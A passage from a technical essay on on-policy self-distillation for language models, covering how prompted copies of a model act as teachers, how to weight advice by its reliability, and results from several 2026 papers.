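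A single label would have the same effect as this text if C were 0.93. If a designer checks a sample of the text's recommendations and finds that only 80% are right, each recommendation should multiply the odds by 4, which requires an exponent $w$ of ln 4/ln 13.5 ≈ 0.53. So C sets the weight of a label directly, while $w$ corrects the weight that the model already gives to the text. A designer could estimate $w$ from states with a known best action, by choosing the value that makes those actions most probable. This is an argument by analogy, not an experimental result.

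It also depends on the assumption that the model reasons coherently. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and describes it as an interpretation that training does not guarantee. A model can respond differently to two wordings of the same advice, which a coherent reasoner would not do. For long outputs, mixing token by token also only approximates mixing whole answers. This is because, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out, a mixture like this is easy to rescale over the possible next tokens but much harder to rescale over all possible sequences.

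*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) took the formula from image generation and applied it to language models. With $w$ at 1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters predicted the last word of a passage correctly 81.3% of the time, up from 73.6%. On arithmetic problems, values slightly above 1 improved accuracy and large values reduced it. *GATS* (2024) used the equivalent of $w$ = 1.5 on the actions of an agent that follows written instructions, and the agent's performance consistently improved. So models sometimes give a prompt too little weight.

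If the mixture is the reference in KL-regularised learning, the best policy is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{text} \mid s,a)^w e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. Here β sets the weight of both the model's habits and the text relative to reward, while $w$ changes only the weight of the text. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) derives the same relation for diffusion models, where switching to a guided reference is equivalent to keeping the old one and adding a reward for whatever the guidance favours. In the example, the text has the same effect as adding 2.6β$w$ to the reward for action 1. The learner therefore prefers action 2 only if its Q-value exceeds that of action 1 by more than 0.4β at $w$ = 1, or 3.0β at $w$ = 2.

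### Learning from a prompted copy

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a language model learns from a copy of itself that receives extra text. It works as follows:

1. The learner receives only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The copy receives the problem and the extra text, such as a worked solution or an error message. At each position in the learner's attempt, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
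3. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the copy's.

The learner later has to work without the text. If $p_t$ is the learner's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t$ is the copy's, a common loss is the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$ over the attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the two distributions and shows that the update is then a policy gradient where each token's advantage is $\ln(q_t/p_t)$, the change in log-probability that the text causes.

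This objective is pure imitation. It corresponds to setting every Q-value to zero in the formula for KL-regularised learning, so the reference itself is the best policy at any β. Success can still influence training by determining which texts the copy receives. Hübotter and colleagues gave the copy error messages and the learner's own successful attempts at the same problem. Their learner reached 48.8% on programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a standard method that learns from reward alone. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

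A full worked solution is not always the best text to show the teacher. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the name of a strategy, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category and the final answer alone. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, each only to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

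| What the copy receives | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, which averaged 657 tokens, but the larger models did better with hints that averaged 18 to 39 tokens. The full solution also changed the copy's probabilities most at every model size, so a large effect on the reference doesn't show that the advice is good. The differences are small, and they come from single runs in which the researchers picked the best of eight checkpoints for each competition. With three runs each, the framing and category hints still beat the full solution on average for the two larger models.

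Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, instead varied how much of the solution the copy received, always including the final answer. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, showing half the reasoning worked best overall. The whole solution worked best on easy problems, half the reasoning on medium ones, and the answer alone on hard ones. They then trained a small controller to choose the amount during training. This beat always showing the full solution by 0.95, 2.05 and 2.33 points at the three model sizes. The learner was still trained only to imitate. Only the controller received a reward, which measured the learner's progress at imitating and how well the copy predicted the reference solution, not whether the learner solved problems.

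Some of the improvement does not come from the text. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026), the copy scored short, direct answers while in a mode that reasons at length. Without any extra text, accuracy in the reasoning mode rose by 1.8 points. With a polished solution, it rose by 3.1 points, with the full reasoning trace by 2.4, and with the answer to a different problem by 1.7. The polished solution was not significantly better than no text after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the no-text control, researchers would have attributed the whole gain to the text.

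### Weight advice by its reliability

Weighting feedback by its consistency made sense because each label was right or wrong about one action. A single weight suits a long text less well, because the text can be wrong in its conclusion and right about nearly everything else.

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems for which a larger model had written both a correct and an incorrect solution. They gave the copy one of the two solutions and trained the learner only to match the copy's probabilities. For comparison, they also fine-tuned learners directly on the solutions. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

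| Training | Solutions | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation | Incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Fine-tuning | Correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Fine-tuning | Incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 |

To explain why correctness mattered so little in self-distillation, the researchers compared the directions in which different texts would move the learner's token probabilities. A correct and an incorrect solution to a text problem scored 0.86, where 1 means the same direction, and two correct solutions scored 0.89. The difference grew near the final answer, but answers made up only 0.7% of the tokens, and 69% of attempts reached the length limit before stating one.

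The larger model had solved each of these problems at least once, so many of the incorrect solutions were probably near misses. The experiment shows that the final answer is a poor measure of a long text's reliability, but a consistently misleading text might still be harmful.

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of the advice mattered a great deal. It measured how often the copy's scores ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. On competition mathematics, with explanations written by another model, they did so 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Learners that combined these scores with a reward for correct answers, in five different ways, reached 24.2% to 33.9%, while a learner with the reward alone reached 64.2%, so having a reward in the objective did not protect the learner from uninformative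 advice. On biology questions, where a different model received the correct answer, the scores ranked attempts correctly 81% to 92% of the time, and distillation without a separate reward term improved accuracy by 26.8% to 28.0%.

A simpler test is to measure how much the text helps the model before training. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) did this for programming problems with six kinds of context, including expert advice, error messages and other attempts at the same problem. After 50 steps of pure imitation, the learner's improvement was closely proportional to the initial difference in accuracy between the copy that saw the context and the learner. That difference explained 95% of the variation in improvement for one model and 99.6% for another, but the reported significance level implies that the second fit rests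 on only three points.

The lesson changes for prompts because their reliability depends on both the text and the model. A designer should measure reliability by comparing results with and without the text, not just check whether the text is true.

### Let the weight depend on the state

In Advise, feedback has no influence on the policy in a state without labels, and evidence builds up separately in each state as labels are counted. A prompt provides no count of the evidence behind it. Its effect varies between states, but a large change in the model's probabilities doesn't mean there is much evidence for the change.

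Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured where a worked solution helps. They cut off a model's attempts partway through and had it continue with or without the solution. The solution raised the share of correct continuations from 37% to 77% for attempts that had originally failed, but only from 95% to 99% for attempts that had succeeded.

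Hossain and colleagues found that failed attempts were a poor place for advice, whereas Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man teachers got the most from their advice budget by correcting mistakes. Much of the copy's advantage comes from knowing the final answer, which alone raised the recovery rate to 61%. The learner can't reproduce this knowledge when it works without the text. If the copy strongly favours one method after reading one solution and a different method after reading another, the best the learner can do is imitate the average. This argument doesn't apply to a problem with only one reference solution, because there is nothing to average over. The obstacle in that case is that the learner can't yet work the solution out.

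Their method, OASIS, therefore trains only on attempts that reach the correct answer, and usually gives the copy one of the learner's unsuccessful attempts as the extra text. Here are the gains over the untrained model:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, full solution | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

The objective is still imitation, and the correctness check only selects the attempts. OASIS generates 512 attempts per step, where the ordinary method needs about 32, and picks the shortest successful one. The gain may therefore not come entirely from avoiding failures. The 0.14 figure also looks low beside the 4.5 points Tian and colleagues found for a full solution at the same model size, though they picked the best checkpoint for each competition.

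Whether the same text helps or hurts can depend on the type of attempt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced short, direct attempts with long reasoning ones, the gains became losses in both model families they tested. The copy also scored a smaller share of each attempt after the change, so the length of the attempts is not the only possible cause.

This lesson holds, but the model's confidence is a poor substitute for evidence of its reliability. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes TGOPD, a method that tests the teacher on each problem and switches to learning from reward where the teacher does badly. In TGOPD's experiments, the teacher's confidence did not consistently predict its reliability.

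### Do not count dependent evidence twice

Ten labels from a trainer who misunderstands a state give little more information than one. This problem is harder to avoid with prompts because the same model processes every text.

Suppose a designer writes two texts, and each one alone raises the probability of action 1 from 0.1 to 0.6, as in the earlier example. If the texts are independent evidence, the correct combined probability is 0.95, which we get by multiplying the two prompted policies and dividing by the unprompted policy, their shared prior. If one text is a paraphrase of the other, the correct probability is still 0.60, which we get from a geometric average with weights that add up to 1. Multiplying the two prompted policies without dividing by the prior gives 0.69, which is wrong in both cases.

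Setting $w$ = 2 for a single text also gives 0.95, because it counts the text as two independent ones. An exponent above 1 is therefore justified only by evidence that the model underweights the text.

*AVSD* (2026) combines several versions of one solution, which are clearly dependent. It starts from something close to a geometric average, then restores some of the support from individual versions. According to Song and Zheng, it does this because a single version could otherwise suppress a useful token by giving it very little probability.

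The copy can also count evidence twice when it scores an attempt using a critique of that same attempt. The score may then partly measure how well the attempt matches its own description. Nguyen and colleagues tried using critiques of other attempts at the same problem, but the scores still didn't reliably separate correct attempts from incorrect ones, so double counting was not the main fault in that experiment.

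Adding up the scores of many tokens in one answer is a different matter. Shen and colleagues show that, if the probabilities are coherent,

$$\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{text})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{text} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{text} \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part written before token $t$. Each score takes account of the tokens before it, so the total counts the text only once.

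The lesson carries over to prompts, and the most serious violation is a model that treats its own output as new evidence. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the copy received the learner's reasoning but no solution. Accuracy on programming problems rose to 57.1% within 35 steps, then fell to 26.7%. The researchers suggest that the copy's predictions had become self-referential. Training was most stable when the copy received only the solution.

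### Phase advice out or accept a lasting bias

Earlier learners could drop advice because they had since learned from reward. A learner with a prompted reference can also learn from reward if its objective includes it. But the KL-regularised optimum, which *Advantage Matching* (2026) also derives for language models, always keeps the reference as a factor, so at a constant β a preference in the prompted reference permanently biases the policy.

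With pure imitation of a frozen copy, fading the text turns the copy back into the original unprompted model as $w$ falls to zero, so further training pulls the learner back to where it started. The designer has to stop training at the right time instead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, a full reasoning trace added 2 points over training without text after 50 steps. By step 100, with or without the text, the learner was worse than the untrained model.

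Updating the copy can make the advice stronger. If the learner matches the copy exactly and the copy then takes on the learner's weights, the text multiplies the odds by 13.5 again. In the two-action example, the probability of action 1 goes from 0.1 to 0.60, 0.95 and 0.996 in three rounds, and each round raises $w$ by 1. When the learner optimises reward, updating the reference weakens the original advice, but here the text takes the place of the reward, so updating strengthens the advice. This is a worst case, since a coherent model that had fully absorbed a text would not change its probabilities on reading it again.

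The experiments suggest some caution about updating the copy. Tian and colleagues kept it frozen. Hübotter and colleagues either used a moving average of the learner's weights or mixed the current copy with the original, and both approaches made training more stable. Song and Zheng describe a related method, RISE, which builds its teacher by exaggerating the latest improvement. RISE collapsed when the reward-based updates were removed.

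A designer who has a reward can also limit the bias another way. *PBSD* (2026) judges each attempt as good or bad by its outcome, and uses a copy of the model that is given the answer only to adjust how much credit each step gets. The text can then redistribute credit within a successful attempt, but it can't make the model imitate a failed one.

So the lesson holds when there is a reward. Without one, nothing can replace the advice as a training signal, and the options are to accept a lasting bias or stop training early.

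### Never give a useful action zero probability

A reference policy that gives an action zero probability rules it out permanently, whatever the reward. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their theory of web agents by assuming a minimum probability for every action. A language model's softmax never outputs an exact zero, so actions are rarely ruled out in this strict sense. But a probability of one in a million has the same effect if training never samples the action.

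The same can happen to whole answers. If a learner solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that none succeeds. A method that gives the copy the learner's own successes then has no text to give it. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by telling the copy the correct answer, having it write out the reasoning, and keeping only reasoning that reaches that answer. The learner then imitates the copy's probabilities after the copy has read this reasoning. The learner averaged 75.0% across five science and tool-use tasks after ten hours, compared with 73.3% when the text came from its own successes and 70.2% when it came from a stronger model. The correctness check affects only which texts the copy receives, and the objective is again imitation.

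Large exponents cause the opposite problem. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.000001 without the prompt and 0.0001 with it. At $w$ = 3, its weight in the mixture is $0.0001^3/0.000001^2 = 1$. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 in both cases has a weight of only 0.5, so the mixture gives twice as much probability to a token that the prompted model would choose once in 10,000 times. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens that have a very low probability under the prompted model. This makes it safer to exaggerate the prompt's effect, but the excluded tokens again have a probability of exactly zero.

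When there are only a few actions, mixing in a small uniform probability is an easy remedy. It doesn't work for tokens, because if 1% of token choices were uniformly random, a 1,000-token answer would almost certainly contain a random token. The lesson still holds, but a designer should protect whole actions or strategies instead of individual tokens, for example by sometimes taking complete attempts from the unprompted model.

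### What has no earlier counterpart

A label in Advise affects one action in one state, but a sentence in a prompt can change the policy in every state. The learner then has no states where it follows reward alone, and any mistake in the sentence applies everywhere. The sentence can also have unintended effects. When Radevski and colleagues gave the copy a solution to a different problem, the solution still caused about half as much change on text problems as a relevant one did. Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the difference between their smallest learner and its copy to the template that switches on long reasoning, and only 30% to the content of the solution.

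Some of these side effects work against good reasoning. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) found that a copy of the learner given the answer rewards tokens associated with shortcuts and penalises those associated with deliberation. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that every kind of solution text made words such as "wait" and "check" less likely. But reducing the training pressure on those words barely changed how often the learner used them, so the words may not explain the losses.

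Small preferences also add up over a long output. If the prompt makes each token of one answer 1% more likely than its counterpart in another, the difference in log-odds after 1,000 tokens is about 10, or 22,000 to 1. That is as strong as seven net labels at C = 0.8. At β = 0.1, the second answer would need about 1 point more reward to make up the difference, which is often the whole reward for being correct. Because the preference is too small to notice in single tokens, a designer has to measure prior strength by adding up log-probabilities over complete answers.

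Finally, the teacher and learner may share weights. In Advise, the trainer's mistakes and the learner's early errors have different causes, so agreement between them is evidence that they are right. A teacher that is a copy of the learner starts with the same misconceptions. If the model misreads a question, the learner may write a wrong answer and the teacher may approve it for the same reason. A critique by the same model could repeat the error, so further opinions from it are weak evidence. Tests, measured outcomes and solutions from outside the model can expose such a mistake.

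Because the weights are shared, training also affects behaviour that the copy didn't score, which may be how Zhang and colleagues' training on direct answers improved long reasoning. The effects can also go in opposite directions. The full reasoning trace helped SmolLM3 to reason at length after 50 steps, but when the model answered directly, it scored 10.6 points lower than it did after training without text.
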